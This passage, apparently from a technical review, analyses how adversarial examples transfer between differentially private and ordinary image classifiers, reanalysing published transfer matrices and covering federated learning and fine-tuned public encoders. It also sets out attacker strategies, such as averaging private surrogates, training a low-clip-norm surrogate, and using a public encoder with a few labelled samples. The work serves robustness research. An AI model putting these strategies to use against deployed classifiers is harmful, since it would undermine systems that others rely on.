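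A direct attacker sees the noisy weights and uses their actual signs. The average absolute value of a noisy weight is 0.117, so the margin falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.117 = 0.58.

A private surrogate's weights contain noise that the target doesn't share, and this noise reverses the sign of about 16 of the 100 weights. An attacker using the surrogate therefore moves the 16 corresponding inputs the wrong way. This cancels the effect of 16 others, leaving 68% of the original 0.50, or 0.34.

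The L2 column shows the same effect through gradient size and cosine. Noise lengthens the weight vector from 1 to about 1.41, and the noisy weights have a cosine of about 0.71 with the ordinary weights. An ordinary surrogate therefore removes 0.5 × 1.41 × 0.71 = 0.50 from a private target, because the larger gradient exactly offsets the poorer alignment. The cosine between two private models is only 0.5.

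The cancellation holds for any weights w and any noise n with a mean of zero. If the target's weights are w + n, any change δ that the attacker picks without knowing n removes w·δ on average. A direct attacker can pick δ after seeing n, and so does at least as well. Noise that the attacker can't see therefore widens the gap between direct and transferred attacks without weakening the transferred attack on average. With twice as much noise, a direct attack on the private model would remove 0.90, while an ordinary surrogate's examples would still remove 0.50.

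A private target may therefore seem well protected if a transfer attack does much worse than a direct one, even though the transfer attack is no weaker than before. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a metric that compares the two attacks by dividing the effect of the transferred change on the target's output by the effect of the direct attack's change. For an ordinary surrogate in the example, the corresponding ratio falls from 1 to 0.86 when the target becomes private, although the transfer attack is just as effective.

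The example also suggests that an attacker should average the weights of several private surrogates rather than rely on one. Averaging four halves the noise and raises the loss of margin from 0.34 to 0.48.

### Equal damage can fool different numbers of images

Whether an example works depends on the target's margin before the attack, and noise changes that margin too. Suppose every input is 0.5 or −0.5 and the ordinary model's margin is 0.6. An example made on an ordinary surrogate lowers the ordinary target's margin to 0.1, so the attack fails.

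On private targets, the clean margin for this image still averages 0.6, but its standard deviation is 0.5. About 12% of private targets misclassify the clean image. The attack removes 0.50 of margin on average, as it does on the ordinary target, which it never fools. About a third of the private targets that classify the clean image correctly have so little margin that the attack fools them.

The effect reverses for an image whose ordinary margin is 0.4. The attack always fools the ordinary target but only about 47% of the private targets that classify the clean image correctly, because noise gives some of them a larger margin. Noise in the target should therefore raise the success rate when most images have more margin than the attack removes, and lower it when most have less. At a very large r, the attack may already fool an ordinary model on every image, leaving none for noise to make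 vulnerable.

### Clipping gives private models something in common

The linear example includes noise but no clipping. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) splits the error in a private gradient into a bias from clipping and a variance from the noise.

The two kinds of error should affect transfer differently. An attacker who trains a surrogate with the target's privacy settings gets different noise, but much the same clipping bias. The linear example can include this if clipping reverses the sign of the same 25 weights in every private model before the noise is added. The L-infinity attack then removes the following amounts of margin:

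- 0.34 from a private target with a private surrogate,
- 0.25 from a private target with an ordinary surrogate,
- 0.17 from an ordinary target with a private surrogate.

Boenisch and colleagues observed this order when the private surrogates had a C of 1 or 3. A private surrogate beats an ordinary one against a private target once clipping reverses more than about 16 weights, which is the number of signs the private surrogate gets wrong because of its own noise. With twice as much noise, the private surrogate would remove only 0.19 and lose its advantage. A higher C means less clipping and more noise, so private surrogates should become less useful as C rises, which also agrees with the direction of the measured results.

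Nobody has shown that clipping bias is the cause. One could test this by training some surrogates with clipping but no noise, attacking the same private target with all the surrogates, and comparing the cosines. If clipping bias is the cause, the clipping-only surrogates should work best, because they share the target's bias without adding noise of their own.

*Partial sensitivity analysis in differential privacy* (2021) hints that private training changes which pixels a model relies on, as well as scattering its weights around their usual values. In its experiment, a two-layer network learned to tell vertical from horizontal bars in artificial images of 5 × 5 pixels. Training with DP-SGD made the loss much less sensitive to the pixels that formed the bars and more sensitive to unrelated ones. If larger networks behave the same way, an ordinary surrogate's examples would be somewhat less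 effective against private targets, because they concentrate on pixels the private model relies on less. However, the experiment used a measure of sensitivity from privacy analysis, not the gradient that an attacker follows. It also didn't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise.

### Noise that training leaves in place

Later gradients can correct some of the noise that DP-SGD adds, but not the noise in a weight that never affects the training loss. In a linear classifier for MNIST, this includes the weight on any pixel that is black in every training image, because the weight's gradient is a multiple of the pixel's value, which is always zero.

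Noise therefore accumulates in the weight without affecting accuracy on images where the pixel stays black. A direct attacker can exploit the weight by brightening the pixel. An attacker with a surrogate can't tell whether brightening it will help or hurt the attack, so this noise further widens the gap between direct and transferred attacks. Convolutional networks apply the same weights across the whole image, which gives training more chance to correct them.

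### When the loss is not linear

The first-order formula leaves out curvature. If the loss curves by at most β in any direction, the true increase can differ from g·δ by up to ½ · β · r². For a gradient of length 1 and r = 1, the formula predicts an extra loss of at most 1. The error is at most 0.1 when β = 0.2, but it could be as much as 10 when β = 20, which would make the formula useless. In Tursynbek and colleagues' work on MNIST, the private network's loss was far more curved than the ordinary network's, so the formula may be least reliable for private models.

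Later theory takes curvature into account. The theorem behind Zhang and colleagues' work on smooth, well-aligned surrogates gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that don't share adversarial examples, adds an upper bound. Transfer becomes less likely when the gradients are smaller or less similar. The two bounds are closer together for smoother models, so gradient similarity predicts transfer better for them. For a private target with a rough loss surface, a low cosine similarity between gradients is weaker evidence that transfer attacks will fail.

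Zheng and colleagues replace the angle between two gradients with a distance between two distributions of models, counting only the differences that affect adversarial loss. But they did not consider private models when they derived their limit, and it doesn't show how σ or C would change that distance.

### What Boenisch and colleagues measured and what they inferred

Boenisch and colleagues give several possible reasons why private models are easier to fool and why adversarial examples made on them transfer poorly to ordinary models. They draw mainly on work by Demontis and colleagues.

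They attribute the vulnerability of private targets to gradient size. They measured larger gradients in private models, but not at the pixels, where the theory applies. Their figures also don't relate the gradients to the margin, so part of the difference could come from the scale of the scores.

In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) calculated the length of the gradient at the input pixels for each MNIST test image, using a private model (ε = 3, 98.1% accuracy) and an ordinary one (99.1% accuracy). The ordinary model's gradient lengths formed a single peak, while the private model's formed two, with many images at much smaller values than the ordinary peak and some at very large ones.

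Wu and colleagues think clipping probably caused the second group. Rare or difficult images produce large training gradients, which clipping cuts the most, so the model never learns those images properly. Low confidence on them would also enlarge their loss gradients. This evidence suggests that private models don't simply have larger gradients, and that transfer attacks might succeed mostly on a minority of unusual images. Comparing each image's gradient with the attack's outcome would test this.

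Gradient size also can't explain everything Boenisch and colleagues observed. When a private surrogate and an ordinary one attack the same private target, the target's gradient is the same in both cases. If the private surrogate does better, as it did at low values of C, the cause must be the direction of its examples or how the attack behaves on the surrogate's loss surface.

Boenisch and colleagues suggest that the loss surface explains why private surrogates do poorly against ordinary targets. A private model's loss might be so variable that an attack settles on features that a more stable model lacks. They left measuring this to future work. Testing it would require several private models trained with the same settings, because Demontis and colleagues define variability as a difference between training runs, not roughness within one model.

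They also mention decision boundaries, citing a picture by Tursynbek and colleagues in which private training produced smaller and more fragmented decision regions. Small regions would make a private target easier to fool with any change to its input, including a transferred one, but wouldn't explain why one surrogate would do better than another.

Their most direct evidence about direction is visual. With r fixed at 0.3, PGD's changes to images formed connected patches when the surrogate was ordinary, and looked more like random noise the more private the surrogate was. An attack that follows noise in the weights would produce such changes, but a few images can't show how much of the pattern two private models share.

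Boenisch and colleagues propose regularising the gradients during private training as a possible remedy. Wu and colleagues, including Boenisch, later trained private models on noisy copies of each image, which shifted the input gradients towards smaller values. In the first-order account, smaller gradients protect against both direct and transferred attacks, provided the margins don't shrink with them. Reducing only the random part of the weights would mainly help against direct attacks.

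## Measured transfer between private and non-private models

A differentially private target often makes more errors than a non-private one even without an attack. How an experimenter counts those errors can determine which model looks easier to fool.

In this invented case, an attacker crafts examples on one surrogate and tries them on an ordinary target and on a private one.

| | Ordinary target | Private target |
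|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | 57% | 49% |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 38 | 21 |
| Share of correct answers overturned | 40% | 30% |

The private target ends with the lower accuracy, yet the attack overturned a smaller share of its correct answers (21 out of 70, compared with 38 out of 95). The share is

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy,

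provided that no altered image turns a wrong answer into a right one. An experimenter can avoid that assumption by attacking only images that the target classifies correctly.

Even this share can mislead, because the two targets get different images right. Suppose both targets correctly classify 690 of 1,000 images, and the attack overturns 207 of these answers for each target, or 30%. The ordinary target also gets 260 harder images right and loses 173 of them, or 67%. It therefore loses 40% of its correct answers overall, but the increase above 30% comes entirely from images that the private target had already got wrong. The fairest comparison uses only images that both targets classify correctly.

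Some papers score the surrogate instead. *StyleAT* (2026), on defending face recognition, divides an attack's success rate on each other model by its success rate on the surrogate and averages the results. A score of 1 means that the attack works as well on the other models, on average, as on the surrogate. But *StyleAT* defines the success rate as one minus the accuracy under attack, so it includes mistakes the model makes on clean inputs. The private target above would count as fooled 51% of the time, although it misclassifies 30% of inputs without any attack.

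*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the surrogate's loss and the target's loss on the same example, and treats a small gap as strong transfer. But an example that fools neither model also produces a small gap. The loss also depends on a model's confidence, so the gap is a poor measure for comparing private targets with non-private ones.

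### The 2021 experiment

Boenisch and colleagues trained their custom network on MNIST once with ordinary SGD and four times with DP-SGD, with σ fixed at 1.3 and C set to 1, 3, 5 and 10. The four private models therefore have the same privacy budget. The paper doesn't give its value, but standard accounting for these settings gives an ε of roughly 2 at δ = 0.00001. They also ran direct attacks on models with other values of σ, but the transfer rates they published for this experiment include private models only at σ = 1.3.

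They chose 1,000 correctly classified test images for each target model, crafted adversarial examples from them on each surrogate, and counted how many fooled the target. The next table gives the success rates (in %) for 40 steps of PGD with an L-infinity limit of r = 0.3. Figures in brackets are for direct attacks, where the surrogate and the target are the same network.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
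|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (100) | 58 | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| C = 1 | 79 | (99) | 91 | 92 | 86 |
| C = 3 | 60 | 83 | (99) | 81 | 84 |
| C = 5 | 37 | 59 | 55 | (100) | 66 |
| C = 10 | 10 | 18 | 22 | 36 | (99) |

The Carlini-Wagner attack gave much lower rates. The second column shows the L2 size of the changes it needed on each surrogate.

| Surrogate | Size of change | Ordinary target | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
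|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | (100) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| C = 1 | 1.37 | 3 | (100) | 12 | 16 | 19 |
| C = 3 | 1.17 | 1 | 6 | (100) | 6 | 11 |
| C = 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (100) | 3 |
| C = 10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (100) |

The zeros in the bottom row suggest that the scoring didn't count the targets' mistakes on clean inputs as successes. If it had, even useless examples should have succeeded against the private targets a percent or two of the time.

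The low rates elsewhere are what one would expect from examples that stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

### From ordinary models to private ones and back

Boenisch and colleagues conclude from both attacks that adversarial examples transfer less well from private models to non-private ones than in the opposite direction. The Carlini-Wagner results show this for every private model, with transfer rates of 4% to 10% from non-private to private and 0% to 3% from private to non-private. But fooling the private surrogate with C = 10 took changes little more than a third the size of those needed to fool the non-private surrogate, and such small changes would probably transfer badly in any direction.

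PGD removes most of this problem by giving every surrogate the same limit. The changes can still differ somewhat in total size, because PGD doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is zero. Under PGD, the direction of the difference depends on C.

| Private model | Ordinary to private | Private to ordinary | Size needed to fool the private model directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 58% | 79% | 1.37 |
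| C = 3 | 60% | 60% | 1.17 |
| C = 5 | 68% | 37% | 0.80 |
| C = 10 | 70% | 10% | 0.45 |

The conclusion holds for C = 5 and C = 10. At C = 3 the rates are equal, and at C = 1 examples transfer more easily from the private model to the ordinary one.

The last column suggests why. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a change of 1.20 to fool the ordinary model directly. By that measure, the model with C = 1 was harder to fool than the ordinary one, the model with C = 3 was about as hard, and the other two were easier. In each pair, examples transferred more easily towards the model that was easier to fool, as Demontis and colleagues' account implies. On this reading, the asymmetry depends on which model is easier to fool, and private training can make a model either easier or harder to fool.

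The linear example with noise in the weights explains how the transfer rates change with C. In that case, more noise weakens adversarial examples made on a private surrogate but, on average, not those made on an ordinary surrogate. In the experiment, transfer rates from ordinary to private models varied by only 12 percentage points, while those from private to ordinary models fell from 79% to 10%.

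The linear example can't explain the 79% at C = 1. In that example, transfer would be equal in both directions without noise, and noise can only favour transfer from the ordinary model to the private one. Something other than noise must have helped the surrogate with C = 1. Clipping is the obvious candidate, since the same network trained with clipping but no noise also needed larger changes than the ordinary one.

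### Private surrogates against private targets

On average, attacks from an ordinary surrogate succeeded against private targets about as often as attacks from a different private model, although Boenisch and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial examples transfer better among private models than between private and ordinary ones. Under PGD, the mean success rate was 64% both over the 12 pairs of different private models and for the ordinary surrogate against the four private targets. Under Carlini-Wagner, both means were about 6%.

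The PGD results fit the more specific claim in every case: private surrogates with C = 1 or 3 work better against private targets than the ordinary surrogate does. Examples crafted on the surrogate with C = 1 fooled the other private targets 86% to 92% of the time, while those crafted on the ordinary surrogate fooled the same targets 60% to 70% of the time. With C = 3, the range was 81% to 84%, compared with 58% to 70% for the ordinary surrogate. The surrogate with C = 5 did about as well as the ordinary one, and the surrogate with C = 10 did far worse.

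For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the advantage is clear only at C = 1. The surrogate with C = 3 beat the ordinary surrogate by one or two percentage points, a difference too small to establish with 1,000 images.

One possible explanation is that a network with a low C is a good surrogate for any target. The network with C = 1 was slightly more robust than the ordinary network, and Zhang and colleagues found that slightly robust surrogates transfer well. Adversarial examples from the C = 1 network also fooled the ordinary target 79% of the time, so they aren't specific to private models.

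But that can't be the whole explanation. Attacks made on the surrogate with C = 3 fooled the private target with C = 1 on 83% of images and the ordinary target on only 60%, even though the private target was harder to fool directly. The two private models must therefore have had something in common that the ordinary one lacked, possibly the effects of clipping.

The plain linear example predicts the opposite result because its private models contain unrelated noise. The version with shared clipping effects puts the private surrogate ahead and matches the order of the Carlini-Wagner rates at C = 1 and C = 3. But it still predicts that examples transfer better from ordinary to private models than from private to ordinary ones, so it fails for PGD at C = 1 and doesn't explain the tie at C = 3.

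Attacks have also transferred better when the surrogate matched the target in whether it was adversarially trained. In *RobustBlack* (2024), robust surrogates raised success rates against robust targets by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, ordinary surrogates had success rates averaging 35 points higher than robust ones.

Guessing wrong about a private target might weaken the attack less. Under both attacks, the surrogate with C = 1 did better than every other surrogate that attacked the same target. Its score under PGD, by the measure used in *StyleAT*, is 0.88, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary surrogate and 0.22 for the one with C = 10. On this evidence, an attacker who knows that a target is private but doesn't know its C would do best to train the surrogate privately with a low C. Copying the target's settings exactly could be a mistake if its C is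 high, but the matrix doesn't include transfer between two networks trained with the same settings.

### Targets with a high clip norm

Boenisch and colleagues also report that models trained with higher clip norms are more vulnerable to transfer. Averaging each target's column under PGD, without the direct attack, gives 77% for C = 10 and 55% for C = 1. Most of this gap arises because the C = 1 average includes attacks from the C = 10 surrogate, which transferred badly to every target, while the C = 10 average excludes them.

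Only three surrogates attacked both the target with C = 1 and the target with C = 10. From the first target to the second, the success rate rose from 58% to 70% for the ordinary surrogate, from 83% to 84% for the surrogate with C = 3, and from 59% to 66% for the surrogate with C = 5, an average increase of about 7 points. But the surrogate with C = 1 did worse against the target with C = 10 than against the one with C = 5. A high C probably makes a target more vulnerable to transferred examples, but only moderately.

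Direct attacks show a much larger difference. At r = 1, the boundary attack fooled the network with C = 10 four times as often as the one with C = 1. The Carlini-Wagner examples from the ordinary surrogate, with changes of about 1.20, fooled the target with C = 1 only 4% of the time and the target with C = 10 only 10% of the time. This transfer attack therefore failed to exploit most of the extra weakness at C = 10, as expected from the linear example.

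Boenisch and colleagues also write that the models on which PGD stalled seem the most vulnerable to transfer. The two tables, where σ is always 1.3, include none of those models, so the published support for this claim is their separate test of three masked models.

### Comparing a private target with an ordinary one

Testing whether private training makes a target easier to fool by transfer requires comparing targets under the same surrogate. The four private surrogates allow this comparison. PGD examples made on each of them fooled every other private target more often than they fooled the ordinary target. For the surrogate with C = 5, for example, the rates were 55% to 66% against private targets and 37% against the ordinary one.

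The comparison is missing for the ordinary surrogate, the one an attacker is most likely to have. The only ordinary target with the same architecture is the surrogate itself, so the 100% success rate against it comes from a direct attack rather than transfer. The comparison would have needed a second ordinary network, trained from different random weights. If PGD examples had fooled that network 80% of the time, private training would appear to protect against attacks from an ordinary surrogate, whereas a rate of 40% would suggest that it makes them more successful.

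The nearest substitute is a Carlini-Wagner result in which examples from the non-private custom network fooled a non-private LeNet 2% of the time, compared with 4% to 10% for private targets. But LeNet has a different architecture, which alone could explain the difference.

A further control would test how often random changes fool the targets. With r = 0.3, an attacker can shift every pixel by nearly a third of the range, and a fragile network may fail on such an image even if the change was not optimised. The surrogate with C = 10 gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its examples obeyed the same limit and fooled the targets with C = 1, 3 and 5 on 18%, 22% and 36% of images, and random changes would presumably do no more damage. The ordinary surrogate fooled the same targets on 58%, 60% and 68% of images, so most of its success was probably real transfer.

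### One network per setting

With 1,000 images, a success rate near 60% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, which is small compared with most of the differences above. The larger uncertainty comes from training. Boenisch and colleagues report no repeated runs, so each row and each column depends on a single network. If the network with C = 1 was an unusually good surrogate, all four of its transfer rates would be too high.

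*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a replication study, argues that private training adds randomness and variability that ordinary training doesn't have. It proposes a procedure for checking whether an apparent improvement is statistically significant. For a transfer matrix, that would mean training several networks per setting and comparing the differences between settings with the spread of results within each setting.

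The decline in surrogates' success rates as C rises is less likely to be an accident. Their success rates against the ordinary target fell from 79% to 60%, 37% and 10%, and four networks would line up in this order by chance only once in 24 times. Boenisch and colleagues say that LeNet gave similar results for both attacks, which would amount to a second set of trained networks, but they don't publish those figures.

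Surrogates and targets also shared a training set, which *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) notes is common practice. An attacker of a private target would usually have only similar data, and it is unclear how much that would lower the success rates. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that attacks from an ordinary surrogate trained on data from only a limited number of users could still transfer to a jointly trained model.

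### Private models in federated learning

Most later work on the robustness of private models, including the 2026 theorem of Xu and Chen, concerns direct attacks. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, lists private models as easier to fool but calls for further study of when DP-SGD and robustness are compatible. Bu and Zhang use "transferability" to mean that private models' robustness carries over from one kind of attack to another, not that attacks carry over from one model to another.

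The closest later measurements come from *federated learning*, in which several data owners, called clients, train a model together without sharing their records. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and sends back the result. A malicious client can craft adversarial examples on its copy and use them against the other clients' copies. This is a transfer attack only if the copies differ, since an attack on a model with the same weights is direct. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) explains that such transfer attacks become more effective as the clients' models become more alike.

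In *Fed-Safe*, Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen (2023) studied three clients with medical images, which were MRI scans of brain tumours and slides of lymph-node tissue. The server retrained the shared model on adversarial examples, and in their own method it also added separate noise to the copy sent to each client. They compared average attack success (in %) with and without differential privacy. The values labelled ε in the table appear to be the attack size r.

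| r | Tissue, not private | Tissue, private | MRI, not private | MRI, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.21 | 5.09 | 2.74 | 0.31 |
| 0.03 | 9.97 | 8.72 | 3.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 9.53 | 7.87 | 12.67 | 0.32 |
| 0.07 | 19.04 | 16.67 | 6.29 | 0.32 |
| Average | 12.19 | 9.58 | 6.41 | 0.32 |

Darzi and colleagues take this as evidence that differential privacy can make models more robust, but the MNIST results suggest the opposite for most settings. The MRI figures are hard to accept at face value because the attack's success rate stayed at about one image in 300 while r grew sevenfold. Masked gradients could produce this result, as could a model that gives almost every scan the same label.

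Darzi and colleagues' scoring can't rule out the second possibility. It counts an attack as successful when the predicted label changes, even if the original label was wrong. A model that always outputs "no tumour" would have an attack success rate of 0%. The private models' accuracy on clean images would resolve this, but the paper doesn't report it alongside these rates or give a privacy budget. All the models had also undergone adversarial retraining, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of privacy alone.

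The separate noise in each client's copy may matter more for transfer. Darzi and colleagues found that, with an undefended shared model, attacks succeeded about as often on the other clients as on the attacker's own copy. Under both of their defences, success on the attacker's copy was about two to four times the average. Noise that differs between copies turns a direct attack into a transfer attack, which the linear example predicts will weaken it. But adversarial training showed a similar gap without that noise, so the noise can't be the only cause.

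*Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, used the same kinds of images and included differential privacy in training. With 40 steps of PGD, the average success rate across all clients, including the attacker, was 33% for one type of brain tumour, 64% for another and 82% for tissue slides. The attack succeeded less often on other clients than on the attacker's own model, which Darzi and colleagues attribute to differential privacy. But attacks usually lose strength in transfer anyway, so the claim needs a comparison with clients trained without differential privacy, which they don't provide. They call differential privacy an option but "not very reliable".

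A 2026 theorem by Xiong and colleagues covers transfer between clients trained without privacy. It bounds the gap between two clients' losses by a constant times the distance between their weights, and bounds that distance by how much their data differ. Independent privacy noise would move the weights further apart and so raise the bound. This would weaken the theorem's guarantee, but it doesn't show that noise would stop examples from transferring.

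### Other kinds of private training

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is an alternative to DP-SGD for training a private model from scratch. The owner splits the sensitive data among many "teacher" models. The teachers label a set of public images by a noisy vote, and the owner trains a "student" model on those images and labels. The student is the model that users can query.

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) tested PATE and DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they offer some protection against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen trigger later causes the model to make a mistake. Differential privacy can directly weaken such an attack because it limits the influence of individual training records. A transfer attack doesn't alter the training data, so these results don't carry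 over to it.

PATE students plausibly behave more like ordinary models. The noise is added to the teachers' votes rather than the student's weights, so the student should lack the random weight changes that make high-C surrogates so poor. An attacker may also be able to download the images the student trained on. Both would favour transfer, but there seems to be no published test for PATE students, or for text classifiers trained privately from scratch.

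*Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) optimised small image changes using one network, then applied them to ten unseen networks trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1.56 and δ = 0.00001 to infer whether a given image had been in the training set. Attacks that used the changes did significantly better than the attacks without them, so changes crafted on one network can reveal something about private networks whose weights the attacker has never seen. The experiment didn't measure how often the changes caused a wrong label.

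## Private targets fine-tuned from a public model

Boenisch and colleagues trained every weight of their private models from scratch. Many accurate private models start instead from a network trained on public data, which the owner then fine-tunes on the sensitive data with DP-SGD. Earlier work on this approach trained an especially small share of the weights on the sensitive data, according to *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023). Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 models, for example, have a privately trained final layer on top of a public network.

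When a private target is fine-tuned from a public model, the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The public layers contain no privacy noise, and anyone can download them. If the owner leaves them unchanged, an attacker who knows which public model the owner used already has most of the target's weights.

### A private head on public features

The public part, called the encoder, turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x), its features. The private part, or head, gives each label k the score w_k · h(x) + b_k. The correct label y leads a wrong label k by

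v · h(x) + b_y − b_k, where v = w_y − w_k.

A small change δ to the pixels changes the features by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of the features' derivatives with respect to the pixels. The attacker can compute J exactly, so the only unknown is v.

Suppose the attacker trains a substitute head on similar data and gets u in place of v. Under an L2 limit, the best attack on the substitute has length r and points along −Jᵀu. It reduces the target's lead by

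r · ‖Jᵀv‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between Jᵀu and Jᵀv. This is the earlier rule for transferred examples, except that the two gradients now differ only because the heads differ. If the encoder's features move equally easily in every direction, θ is simply the angle between u and v.

The head is also small, with 5,130 weights for ten classes on a ResNet-18's 512 features, compared with about 11 million weights in the whole network. Training fewer weights adds less total noise. With σ = 1.3 and batches of 250, the noise vector in one step has a length of about 0.4C for the head and 17C for the whole network, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most C. The head that DP-SGD produces should therefore be much closer to one an attacker could fit without noise, if the attacker has suitable data.

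### A case with two features

In this made-up case, an image has features (0.5, 0.5) and one of two possible labels. The private head is v = (0.6, 0.8) with no offsets, so the correct label leads by 0.7. The attacker can move the features by a distance of 1 in any direction.

| Head the attacker uses | Cosine with the private head | Lead after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the private head itself | 1.00 | −0.30 |
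| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | −0.26 |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The first two attacks succeed and the others fail. The attack requires the cosine between the substitute and the private head to be above 0.7, which means an angle of less than about 46°.

An attacker with no labelled data can't train a substitute, but can still push the features as far as possible from their clean values. Here the features can move equally far in every direction, so the attacker has to pick a direction at random, and about a quarter of directions fool the target. With 512 features, a random direction would almost always fail, because it typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given head.

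Real encoders respond more strongly to some changes than to others. Suppose the image has two pixels, and the encoder multiplies changes in the first by 4 and leaves changes in the second as they are. With r = 0.3, a direct attack reduces the lead by 0.76. An attack using the substitute head (1, 0), which failed before, now reduces it by 0.72 and succeeds. The two heads are still 53° apart, but their pixel gradients are only 18° apart because both attacks mostly change the first pixel. Pushing the features as far as possible also changes that pixel, but without a head the attacker doesn't know whether to brighten or darken it, so the attack works half the time.

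The encoder's sensitivity can also work against the attacker. If the encoder amplified the second pixel instead, the cosine between the pixel gradients for the substitute (1, 0) and the private head would fall to 0.18.

### Attacks that use only the public encoder

No one seems to have published an experiment testing these attacks on a target fine-tuned with DP-SGD. The closest evidence comes from targets that are private only in that their owners keep the weights secret.

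*Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) describes an attack by Wang and colleagues that alters one image until its features resemble those of another. If the features become identical, every head gives both images the same label, so noise in a private head offers no protection. The difficulty is making the features similar enough while keeping the change to the image within r.

A survey, *Federated and Transfer Learning* (2022), reports that adversarial examples made only with the pretrained model fooled targets with a retrained last layer, and that such attacks also worked after owners fine-tuned the whole network. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples transferred better between networks linked by fine-tuning than between independently trained ones. The paper warns that an attacker could publish a pretrained model to attack the models others build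 on it.

Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, compared several ways of using a public encoder. Their models classify EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. The attacker had the encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, and never queried the target. The targets in the table below predicted which of four movements a person was imagining, and the attacker altered the recordings to make the predictions wrong. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged across three encoders. Accuracy is the mean over the four classes, so guessing gives 25%.

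| Attack | Encoder unchanged | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Push the features away from their clean values | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Move them towards the nearest wrong class | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Train a substitute head | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Compare with the average features of each class | 19.3 | 8.0 |
| The same, after rescaling the features | 27.3 | 12.8 |

The last two attacks average the features of the 20 recordings in each class instead of training a head. They score a new recording by its cosine similarity to each average, and use a single FGSM step to lower the correct class's score relative to the others. The rescaling shrinks directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot, because 20 examples give a poor estimate of the average in those directions.

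As in the two-feature case, pushing without labels did little, and better information about the classes helped. A trained head probably did worse than class averages because 20 examples per class are too few to fit it well, so an attacker with more data might find that the trained head does better. With 100 recordings per class, the best attack's average drop across the six kinds of target rose from 20 to 30 points.

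The attacker's recordings came from the same pool as the target's training data, but none were in the training set. In a separate test, Cong and colleagues used 74 recordings per class from a single person in another dataset, made with different equipment. The average drop was still 16.7 points, so the attack doesn't need closely matched data.

### When the owner also changes the public layers

An owner may also use DP-SGD to update some or all of the encoder. The features' derivatives then change from J to a matrix J′ that the attacker doesn't know. Even an attacker who guessed the head perfectly would compute the gradient as Jᵀv, while the target's gradient would be J′ᵀv. DP-SGD also adds noise to the updates of every layer the owner trains. But the target and the attacker's copy still start from the same weights, unlike two networks trained from scratch.

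Across the three EEG tasks and the three general-purpose encoders, the best attack lowered accuracy by 31.8 points when the encoder was unchanged and by 14.0 points when the owner had fine-tuned the whole network. Fine-tuning the encoder seems to weaken the attack, but the fully fine-tuned targets may also have been harder to fool directly.

Full fine-tuning protected targets much less with a fourth encoder, MIRepNet, pretrained specifically for imagined movements. The attack lowered the accuracy of fully fine-tuned targets from 58.3% to 9.7% on people absent from the training data, and from 70.5% to 10.6% on people included in it. Even an attack that pushed the features without using labels lowered accuracy to 33.1% and 31.5%, respectively. An encoder built for the target's task probably needs little adjustment, and the directions in which its features move most easily are likely to affect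 the head's predictions.

*Low-rank adapters* lie between the two approaches. The owner keeps a public weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two much thinner matrices, training only A and B. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs and adapters of rank 8, the owner trains 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. The adapted layer's output differs from the public layer's only because of the part of the input that lies in the eight directions set by A. A random change to the input has on average less than 1% of its squared length in those directions, so the adapter might leave the effect of a perturbation made on the public model largely unchanged.

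That estimate may be too favourable to the attacker, because training turns the eight directions towards whatever matters for the task, and an attack concentrates on the same things. A test with private adapters would settle this. No such test seems to be available for images or language models, though the literature on adapters is large enough that one may exist. The inputs to a language model are words, so the attacker also can't add a small change to each input number and would have to use the public model to choose which words to replace.

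### Fine-tuned speech recognition

The largest measured effect of a shared public model comes from speech recognition. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic speech, without differential privacy. They altered recordings using only the public model and kept the added noise at least 27 decibels below the speech, or at most about a five-hundredth of its power.

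They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the model adds many words. The fine-tuned models' average rate rose from 16.4% on clean recordings to 92.6% on altered ones. The public models, which were attacked directly, averaged 136%. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the damage but left the transcripts nearly useless.

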